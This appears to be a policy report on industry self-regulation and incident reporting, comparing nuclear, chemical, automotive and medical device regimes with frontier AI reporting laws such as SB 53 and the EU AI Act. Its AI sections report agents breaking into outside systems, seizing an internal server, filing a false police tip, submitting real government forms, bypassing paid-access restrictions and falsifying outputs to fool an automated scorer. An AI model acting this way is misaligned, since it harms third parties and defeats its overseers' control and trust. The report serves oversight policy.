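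*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified weaknesses in Responsible Care while the program was still young. By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cited a federal report that credited the study with helping to improve Responsible Care. King concluded that successful programs tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or the government, impartial compliance checks, and a way to revise their rules.

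The companies' emissions reports were also self-reports, but the law required members and non-members to report the same things in the same form, so outsiders could compare them. King and Lenox observed that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be very hard to repeat for AI today, because outsiders mostly have only what each company chooses to publish.

### Offshore drilling: standards written by the industry

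In offshore drilling, the weakness was in the standards. Before 2010 the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency, regulated safety on drilling rigs and also collected the government's revenue from them. Many of its rules adopted standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist. The agency could inspect rigs and had to approve plans for each well, but its expertise had fallen behind as companies drilled in deeper water. In the 1990s it considered requiring every operator to have a complete system for managing safety. The industry wrote a voluntary version instead, and the agency still did not require one by the spring of 2010.

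On April 20 that year, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Earlier that day, the crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. Neither the federal rules nor the industry's written standards required the test or explained how to interpret it, so an inspector who checked the rig against them could have found everything in order.

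The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded in 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its work setting safety standards. By then the Interior Department had begun to separate safety regulation from revenue collection and had made safety management systems compulsory, and it later required outside audits of those systems. The commission also urged the industry to create a self-policing safety institute, modeled on the nuclear power industry's and independent of oil industry lobbyists. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

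California's SB 53 carries a similar risk, because large AI developers choose the standards in their own safety frameworks. If every framework omits the same hazard, a company could comply with its own rules and still miss that hazard.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear plant operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' fear after the accident that one more failure at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

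INPO added a second set of inspections by people who knew how to run a reactor, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to license plants, station its own inspectors at them and order shutdowns. INPO's teams include engineers on loan from other companies, and they spend days watching how operators and managers work. INPO then grades the plant and shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. An executive who might dispute a government fine would find it harder to dismiss a bad grade in front of peers who run the same kind of plant.

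Insurance adds a financial incentive. The companies own a mutual insurer that requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has a direct reason to care how well the others run their reactors.

The regulator's power made it dangerous to ignore INPO. King and Lenox quoted Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They reported that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. INPO needed this support at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where it had criticized management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant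 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike King and Lenox, he had no non-members to compare with members, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO and government inspectors both missed damage that developed over several years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

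### Could AI companies copy the nuclear model?

In September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry body that would set common safety standards for the most powerful AI models, according to the technology publication The Information, as cited in International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, with more demanding tests and audits as models became more capable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported slowing down.

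Later that month, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposed that frontier developers create a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. The idea resembles the nuclear arrangement. If all members had to help pay for one member's accident, each would have a reason to insist that the others behaved safely.

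An accident at one AI company can affect the others to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials began to press for rules for every developer. There are also few frontier developers, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in 1979, when most sold electricity to captive customers in their own regions. A utility lost little by teaching another how to avoid an accident. An AI company might win customers when a rival has an accident, and it could fall behind if it delayed a product for safety while the rival did not.

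A shared reputation can also encourage the wrong response. King and Lenox pointed out that chemical companies were protecting their public image, and that a trade association can do this by changing what people think instead of reducing pollution. AI companies have the same option, particularly for accidents in internal testing that no outsider has seen. Nuclear companies inspected one another because an accident at one would hurt them all, but the same shared risk could lead AI companies to keep such accidents quiet.

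Peer inspection would also be difficult because the people best able to understand an incident at OpenAI probably work at Anthropic or Google, and a proper investigation might show them unreleased models and valuable research. An industry body could instead employ permanent investigators and forbid them to share trade secrets, but its members would still have to give those investigators broad access. OpenAI set narrow limits on the researchers it invited in after the Hugging Face attack, even though none of them worked for a competitor.

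Insurance would create pressure only if accidents cost the companies money. Many AI harms may never lead to a claim, because the victim does not know that a model was responsible or cannot prove it. A takeover of a company's own research computers has no outside victim to file a claim. Unless the insurer could inspect records itself, it would depend on its members' self-reports, much as governments do. It would also lack the long record of past accidents that helps other insurers set prices.

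The greatest difference between AI and nuclear power is that American law gives no agency the powers over AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors, where it licenses every plant and keeps inspectors on site. Without a credible threat from outside, a self-regulatory body for AI could end up more like the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program, which relied on encouragement and never expelled anyone. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

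The law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes the industry's plans on broader grounds in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout argues that AI companies want permission to cooperate in ways that antitrust law forbids, a special regulator they could control, and federal rules that would override state law. Teachout says companies can already share safety information without this permission, and that letting them collude would help them form a cartel protected from lawsuits. Dattani and the two co-authors think much less of lawsuits, arguing that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, and that most of these cases end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

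The chemical industry's experience partly supports the companies on collusion. King and Lenox noted that antitrust rules often limit how far an association can punish its members, which was one reason Responsible Care had so little force. An AI safety body might therefore need some legal protection to fine or expel a developer. That protection could cover only safety decisions that a public authority supervises, without letting companies agree on prices or release dates.

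Government agencies, like industry bodies, can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. At the FAA, managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Teachout proposes spreading enforcement among state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and federal agencies, so that a company cannot escape scrutiny by winning over one of them. Several enforcers may disagree and duplicate one another's work, but the Boeing case suggests that having more than one is worth these drawbacks.

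Legal shields are the most serious problem, because a mutual insurer has little reason to police its members if the law protects them from paying for harm. Federal law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, but the companies still have to contribute large sums, and the owner of a damaged reactor can lose an extremely expensive plant. An AI company whose model harms other people may lose very little of its own property, so a similar cap could do much more to weaken its incentive to prevent harm.

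Even a well-designed AI body would not necessarily tell the government about incidents. INPO keeps its plant reports from the public, and King and Lenox described its disclosures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as voluntary. The commission could accept this because it had inspectors at every plant. If disclosure were also voluntary for an AI body, a government without its own inspectors would depend on reports from an organization that the companies controlled.

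## How fully companies report harm when the law requires it

United States law requires carmakers, medical device manufacturers and ordinary employers to report certain harms, whereas American nuclear operators could choose whether to show their regulator what INPO's inspectors had found. The record of reporting under these laws includes long delays and, in some cases, more missing reports than filed ones. Similar duties on frontier developers are too new to have a comparable record.

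Under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reach the authority, is hard to measure because the authority's files contain only reported events. Measuring it requires either a second record of the same events, such as a company's internal database or insurance claims, or an estimate of the missing number from several incomplete lists. Good figures therefore exist for only a few industries, and some of them measure late reporting rather than missing reports.

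### Honda's missing death and injury claims

Since 2003, large carmakers have had to send quarterly "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency. The reports list every claim or notice that blames a vehicle for a death or injury, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage. They are meant to let the agency spot a defect before many people are hurt or killed.

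Between 2003 and 2014, Honda left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. It reported 1,114 over the same period (Americus Times-Recorder, *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*), so NHTSA received about 39% of the claims it should have seen. The shortfall was hard to notice because an agency that receives about 100 claims a year from a carmaker has no obvious reason to suspect that another 150 are missing.

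In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement signed in December 2014, Honda explained the omissions. Staff had not entered the dates when some claims arrived, so those claims were left out of the reports. Coding errors in the reporting system excluded others. Honda had also decided that a "notice received by a manufacturer" did not include certain third-party documents, even though it learned of deaths and injuries from them. It conceded that this reading of the rule was wrong.

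These explanations are consistent with carelessness, but Honda's later conduct is harder to excuse. The company admitted that it learned of the omissions in 2011 and waited three years to act, according to Claims Journal's *Feds End Honda Probe for Failing to Report Deaths, Injuries* (2016). The missing claims included eight ruptures of Takata airbag inflators, which killed one person and injured seven, as Fortune's *Honda admits under-reporting serious U.S. accidents since 2003* (2014) reported. Takata's inflators could spray metal shards at occupants, and Honda had already recalled more than 7.5 million American cars because of them. The Takata cases were a tiny part of the total, but early warning reports are meant to reveal patterns like this.

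The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, found evidence that Honda's reports were incomplete. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 30, 2014, and a few days later ordered the company to explain itself. Honda acknowledged the omissions before the end of November. In January 2015 it paid $70 million, half for failing to report deaths and injuries and half for failing to report warranty claims and similar data.

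NHTSA set this penalty while Honda was still working out how much it had failed to report, and gave up the right to seek further civil penalties for reporting failures up to that date. In return, Honda had to supply the missing death and injury reports within 60 days, write new procedures, train its staff every year and complete two outside audits. Unusually, it also had to let the public read the audit reports, without claiming legal privilege or business confidentiality over any part of them. The agency closed the case in April 2016. NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016) states that closing the case was not a judgment on how well Honda had carried out the settlement.

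Honda broke the law badly, so its 39% is a poor guide to the average carmaker. But NHTSA also fined Ferrari $3.5 million in 2014 for failures that included not reporting three deaths.

### What Cruise told regulators about its pedestrian crash

In 2021 NHTSA added a reporting requirement with much shorter deadlines for cars that drive themselves or help the driver steer and brake. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes within days of learning about them, and the most serious within one day. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, met the deadline after a crash in 2023 but did not report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

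On the night of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had played or tried to play a video of the whole event at these meetings but had not mentioned the dragging, expecting the officials to see it for themselves. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the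 department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, an omission that a bad connection cannot explain. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a criminal fine of $500,000. California's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, had collected $112,500 from Cruise earlier that year.

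Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to mislead them. That is plausible for the meetings, because employees brought a video showing what they would have been trying to hide. But Cruise's admission to prosecutors about the written report deserves more weight than the conclusions of Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying.

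The officials discovered the omission because a complete video existed, they could demand a copy, and several agencies were sharing information. A single agency that received only the written report would have known when and where the crash happened and that a pedestrian was injured, but would have had little reason to ask what the taxi did next.

### Tesla's late crash reports

The same order generally gave companies one or five days to report a crash after receiving notice of it (Claims Journal, 2025). In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after identifying numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them (NHTSA, 2025). Many of the reports arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

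NHTSA set out its concerns the next month in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists 123 reports as potentially late. Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes in total, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*, so the list covers about 5% of them. Some of the listed reports may have been lawful, because the deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash. A report that arrives seven months after a crash is on time if the company heard about the crash only the day before. NHTSA therefore asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash.

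Tesla had to state in its reports how it learned of each crash. For some crashes on the list, it named as its source an employee's spoken remark, a data privacy request or the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. In those cases, Tesla's automatic systems either missed the crash or weren't how the people who file reports learned of it.

NHTSA also suspected that Tesla had not reported some crashes at all. In September it said it had received allegations that Tesla had left out crashes described in customers' claims, and told the company to list every such case. On October 10 NHTSA sent a revised letter, in which it dropped the demand for a list and instead asked how Tesla handled these claims. It also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported it.

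Tesla sent its initial response on November 21. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", including its process for identifying and investigating incidents. Tesla argued that competitors could use this information, and some of it may be valuable to them. But an outsider would also need to examine the process for identifying incidents to judge whether Tesla had really fixed the fault, and Honda had to let the public read the equivalent findings.

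The audit was still open in April 2026, according to TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, so eight months of inquiry had produced no finding or penalty. According to the October letter, failing to answer fully could bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

When cars are relied on to report their own crashes, the worst crashes may be among the most likely to go unreported. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argued in a June 2026 letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, leaving the company with no data, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators were attacking Tesla's safety claims and had no access to its records, but NHTSA has reached a related conclusion. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced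 Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) noted that limitations in Tesla's data and labeling prevented consistent identification of crashes and "could have led to under-reporting".

AI developers have the same difficulty when an incident corrupts the record of what happened. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own outputs.

### Medical devices: hundreds of thousands of late reports

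Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that a device may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) used its dates to measure how long manufacturers took to report.

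The study, published in the medical journal BMJ, covered first reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, there were more than 4.4 million, of which 13,587 involved deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports late, or about 600,000. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) said 9.1% of all reports arrived after 180 days, so most late reports missed the deadline by months.

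The better estimate of the late share observed in the study is 13.6%. Some headlines give it as one in three, but that figure includes the roughly 15% of reports with missing or invalid dates, which may have been late or on time. Those missing dates are also a serious failure, because without them no one can check compliance.

Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). This suggests that most companies could meet the deadline and that the FDA could have prevented many late reports by pursuing a few manufacturers. It could have identified them without new powers, since the dates were in its own database.

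Everhart and colleagues could count only the reports that arrived. The 4.4 million exclude any injury that a manufacturer never reported, and a manufacturer that recorded a false date for when it learned of an injury would appear to have reported on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the study, that called MAUDE a useful addition to "active surveillance", in which officials search routine medical records for signs of harm instead of waiting for a report.

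### Workplaces, and a figure about doctors

The best-known estimate of underreporting comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Since January 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had 24 hours to report any work injury that puts someone in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA received 10,388 such reports in the first year. In a March 2016 evaluation, it concluded that employers were probably failing to report half or more of severe injuries.

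OSHA based this estimate partly on injury claim counts from state workers' compensation programs. Compensation claims are a good second record because injured workers have a strong reason to file them, whatever their employers prefer. But the estimate is rough, and OSHA published little detail about its method. Most of the reports came from large employers, and OSHA suspected that many smaller ones did not know about the rule.

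Ignorance of the law is a weaker excuse for frontier developers, because there are few of them and they employ lawyers to keep track of new rules. But AI has no good counterpart to the compensation claim, because victims often cannot tell that a model was responsible.

People arguing about self-reporting often cite a much higher figure. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Their review mainly covers doctors and other clinicians, who in many countries report voluntarily and often don't know whether the drug caused the patient's symptoms. The figure is therefore not evidence that drug companies hide 94% of the reactions they know about, and it doesn't apply to companies that have a legal duty to report.

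Clinicians also underreport problems with medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare workers and found that about 45% had encountered a problem caused by a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, so the gap between them is only approximate. Underreporting by clinicians makes companies' reports less complete, because a manufacturer cannot report an injury that no hospital has told it about.

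### Five ways a reporting duty fails

These cases involve five different failures. Each leaves different evidence, so officials have to look in different places to find them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Never detected | The people who file reports don't learn of the event, because monitoring missed it or another department's record never reached them | A news story, lawsuit or insurance claim about an event that is missing from the company's reporting system |
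| Detected but judged not reportable | Staff know of the event but decide that the legal definition excludes it | An internal list of cases that is longer than the list of reports, often with a written reason for each exclusion |
| Reported late | The report arrives after the deadline | A long gap between the date of notice and the date of the report, or many old events in one batch |
| Reported incompletely | The report arrives but omits an important fact | Video, logs or witnesses that show more than the report does |
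| Deliberately hidden | Someone knows that the company should report the event and decides to withhold or falsify it | Messages or testimony showing that knowledge, or evidence that someone altered or deleted records |

One case can involve several of these failures. Honda's reporting system missed claims with missing dates, and Honda decided other claims were not reportable because of how it interpreted the word "notice". It also failed to act for three years after 2011, which comes closer to deliberate hiding, although the settlement contains no such accusation. Cruise's first reports were incomplete, and at least one of them belongs in the last row of the table because of what Cruise later admitted.

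Under a reporting law, the message board that OpenAI's agents used would belong in the first row, because the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what other employees had seen.

An authority's choice of remedy should depend on why the company failed to report. If the company's monitoring missed the event, a larger fine does little. If an executive kept quiet because disclosure would cost more than the likely penalty, better monitoring won't help. If staff read the definition of an incident narrowly, rewriting the definition may be the quickest fix.

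Late reporting is the easiest failure to count because the authority usually has both dates in its own files. Everhart and colleagues could measure it across millions of reports without asking manufacturers for anything. Deliberate hiding is the hardest to count, since establishing even one case usually takes an insider, a prosecutor or an accidental discovery. Published research therefore contains much more about delay than about concealment, of which it documents very little, but this is not evidence that concealment is rare.

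A batch of late reports can also be a good sign. A company that finds a fault in its system and checks years of old data will file many overdue reports at once, and for a while it will look worse than a competitor that has never checked. Tesla says something like this happened. Asking when Tesla first learned of each crash, as NHTSA has done, is the right way to find out, provided the agency can check the answers against something other than Tesla's own account.

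### What mandatory reports have made possible

NHTSA's crash reports have led to investigations, despite the gaps. In October 2024 the agency began examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, can handle sun glare, dust and other conditions that obscure its cameras. Four crash reports under the Standing General Order prompted the inquiry, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

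By March 2026 investigators had identified nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal. They found that the system had not recognized common conditions that impaired its view, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers to their questions also revealed more crashes of the same kind. NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage, which usually comes before any recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2026).

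The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when a camera's view is impaired. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The timing suggests that an earlier report might have led to an earlier repair, though NHTSA does not say when Tesla first heard of the fatal crash or that filing the report prompted the work. At least one of the reports behind this investigation is also among the 123 that NHTSA flagged as potentially late.

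The same order contributed to a second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes with FSD in use. It covered 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA listed the crash reports it had relied on by number so that anyone could look them up, but the public can read much less than the agency can. The two senators complained that Tesla is the only company covered by the order that regularly redacts details of these crashes as confidential business information.

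Four reports were enough to start an investigation into a possible defect. But even thousands of reports would not establish how often the system crashes, because NHTSA does not require companies to say how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies' safety. Incomplete reporting does less damage to an early warning, since several similar crashes can reveal a fault even if others are missing, whereas in a comparison it can make the company that reports least look safer than it is.

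Reports can also prompt an inspection or a repair at a single site. OSHA used its new injury reports to send inspectors to some workplaces it probably would not have visited otherwise. In most cases during the first year, however, it asked employers to investigate and describe what they had fixed. This saved the agency time, but it meant that employers supplied both the injury reports and the evidence that the hazards were gone.

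It is harder to say how many medical device recalls result from mandatory reports. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, an article by CEPR, a Washington think tank that wants tougher regulation, drew on a December 2025 report by Congress's audit office. Companies recalled devices 3,934 times between 2020 and 2024, all voluntarily, and the FDA has ordered only four device recalls since 1990. These numbers show that the company that reports a problem usually also makes the formal decision to act on it. They do not prove that the FDA's database is useless, because a company may call a recall voluntary when it knows that the agency is about to insist.

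*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the records of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% filed by others. Reporting is voluntary, so a legal duty cannot explain the high rate. The rate may be high because a bird strike is seldom anyone's fault and because a pilot, a mechanic and an airport worker may each see the evidence.

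Georgetown University's CSET drew a similar lesson from healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It proposed combining mandatory reports from organizations with voluntary reports from individuals and accounts from the public and journalists, because each leaves gaps when used alone. This would suit AI products with many users, where customers and victims can see some of what goes wrong. It would add less for a model that a developer uses only internally, where there may be no outside witnesses.

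## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported, how fast and to whom

Honda and Cruise broke reporting rules that plainly applied to them, but it is often unclear whether any rule applies to frontier AI incidents. By the end of November 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all broken into other organizations' systems. Yet *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no such incident had clearly met the reporting threshold in American state law, and that no federal law clearly required a report.

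Anyone designing a reporting duty must decide who must report, which events count, when the deadline starts and who receives the report. Three cases from 2026 help test those decisions. One is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic disclosed the other two on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

In the first Anthropic case, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 visa applications were incomplete,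 and the department processed none of them.

In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a tip claiming it might have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

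Anthropic's report also covered cases in which models used a basic software flaw to run commands on outside servers, or got around restrictions on data available only with a token or a fee. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

### Who must report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires incident reports from any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Several of the law's other duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company that passes the computing threshold must still report incidents. The European Union sets its default threshold for the most powerful models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. When Wei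 and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

A threshold based on the computing power used in training is fairly simple to apply, but it is a weak guide to whether a model can send false information to the police. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training fell below California's threshold, SB 53 would encourage a report but not require one, however much harm the model had done.

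The developer is also not always the one running the model. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. SB 53 requires the developer to report any qualifying incident involving its models, so the duty would fall on Google. The laboratory would have no duty under that law, even though it might see the evidence first.

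Federal guidance published in October is broader. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, makes voluntary recommendations for any organization that trains or evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) It suggests that companies using such agents might follow the recommendations too. How developers, deployers and users should divide responsibilities remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, still listed their responsibilities as future work.

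A binding rule could require whoever runs a model to tell the developer about an incident immediately, and require the developer to file the report. That would still leave incidents that nobody can trace. Hugging Face guessed wrong about who had attacked it, and the researchers who found agents on DseWiki had to infer whose they were. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, therefore recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways to attribute agents.

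### Which events count

Under SB 53, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.
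- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. An earlier draft was broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final hearing, lists the changes legislators made to address opposition, including one that limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm". As a result, if thieves copied the weights of California's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

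The same limit weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers only critical safety incidents that could soon kill or badly injure someone. The event must therefore already fit one of the four categories. If a model has endangered people but not yet hurt anyone, the rule applies only if the model also deceived its developer.

GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and the text of the law supports them. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and no public account suggests damage close to $1 billion. The incident comes closest to the law's deception category because the agents falsified some of their outputs, but the METR team found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

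The law also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but this is a weaker reason to exempt the attack, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was also testing whether agents would deceive the company.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report. According to Fischer and Presta, both use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. Officials will therefore receive reports sooner than under California's law, but only about the same rare events.

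The EU's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Another article of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has also stated, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

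OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta, who doubt that the attack fits the Act's definition. The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, but they share the wider concern that future incidents may not be.

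The Act's definition is weak because it depends on results. Suppose two agents escape from the same test in the same way. One destroys a hospital's database, and the other looks around a company's server and leaves. Both escapes reveal the same failure of control, but only the first clearly causes one of the listed harms, so regulators would learn about the failure only if it turned out badly.

OpenAI seems to read the definition narrowly. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and the company had not reported the activity on the German wiki either. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that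 it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report, but the Commission could not have examined that judgment without the researchers' discovery.

The October federal guidance defines an incident by the agent's conduct, which avoids this problem. A "control incident" is a significant action by an agent that breaches its operator's explicit or implicit rules or safeguards. The action must also be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, that is mainly a traditional security incident.

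Hoefer points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The July 5 episode, in which OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of an internal server, would qualify. SB 53 and the EU's definition probably wouldn't cover it.

### Testing and internal use

SB 53 exempts testing incidents only when they involve deception that the test was designed to provoke. A developer would have to report a death that its model caused during an internal test, and any report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Most testing accidents don't have to be reported because they cause no injury.

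OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53 to training and testing would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But it is limited to breaches of a third party's security and confidentiality, so it would probably not cover either of Anthropic's cases, in which the models only filled out public forms. OpenAI deserves credit for proposing to tighten the law, but its proposal fits its own best-known incident much better than the range of things agents have done.

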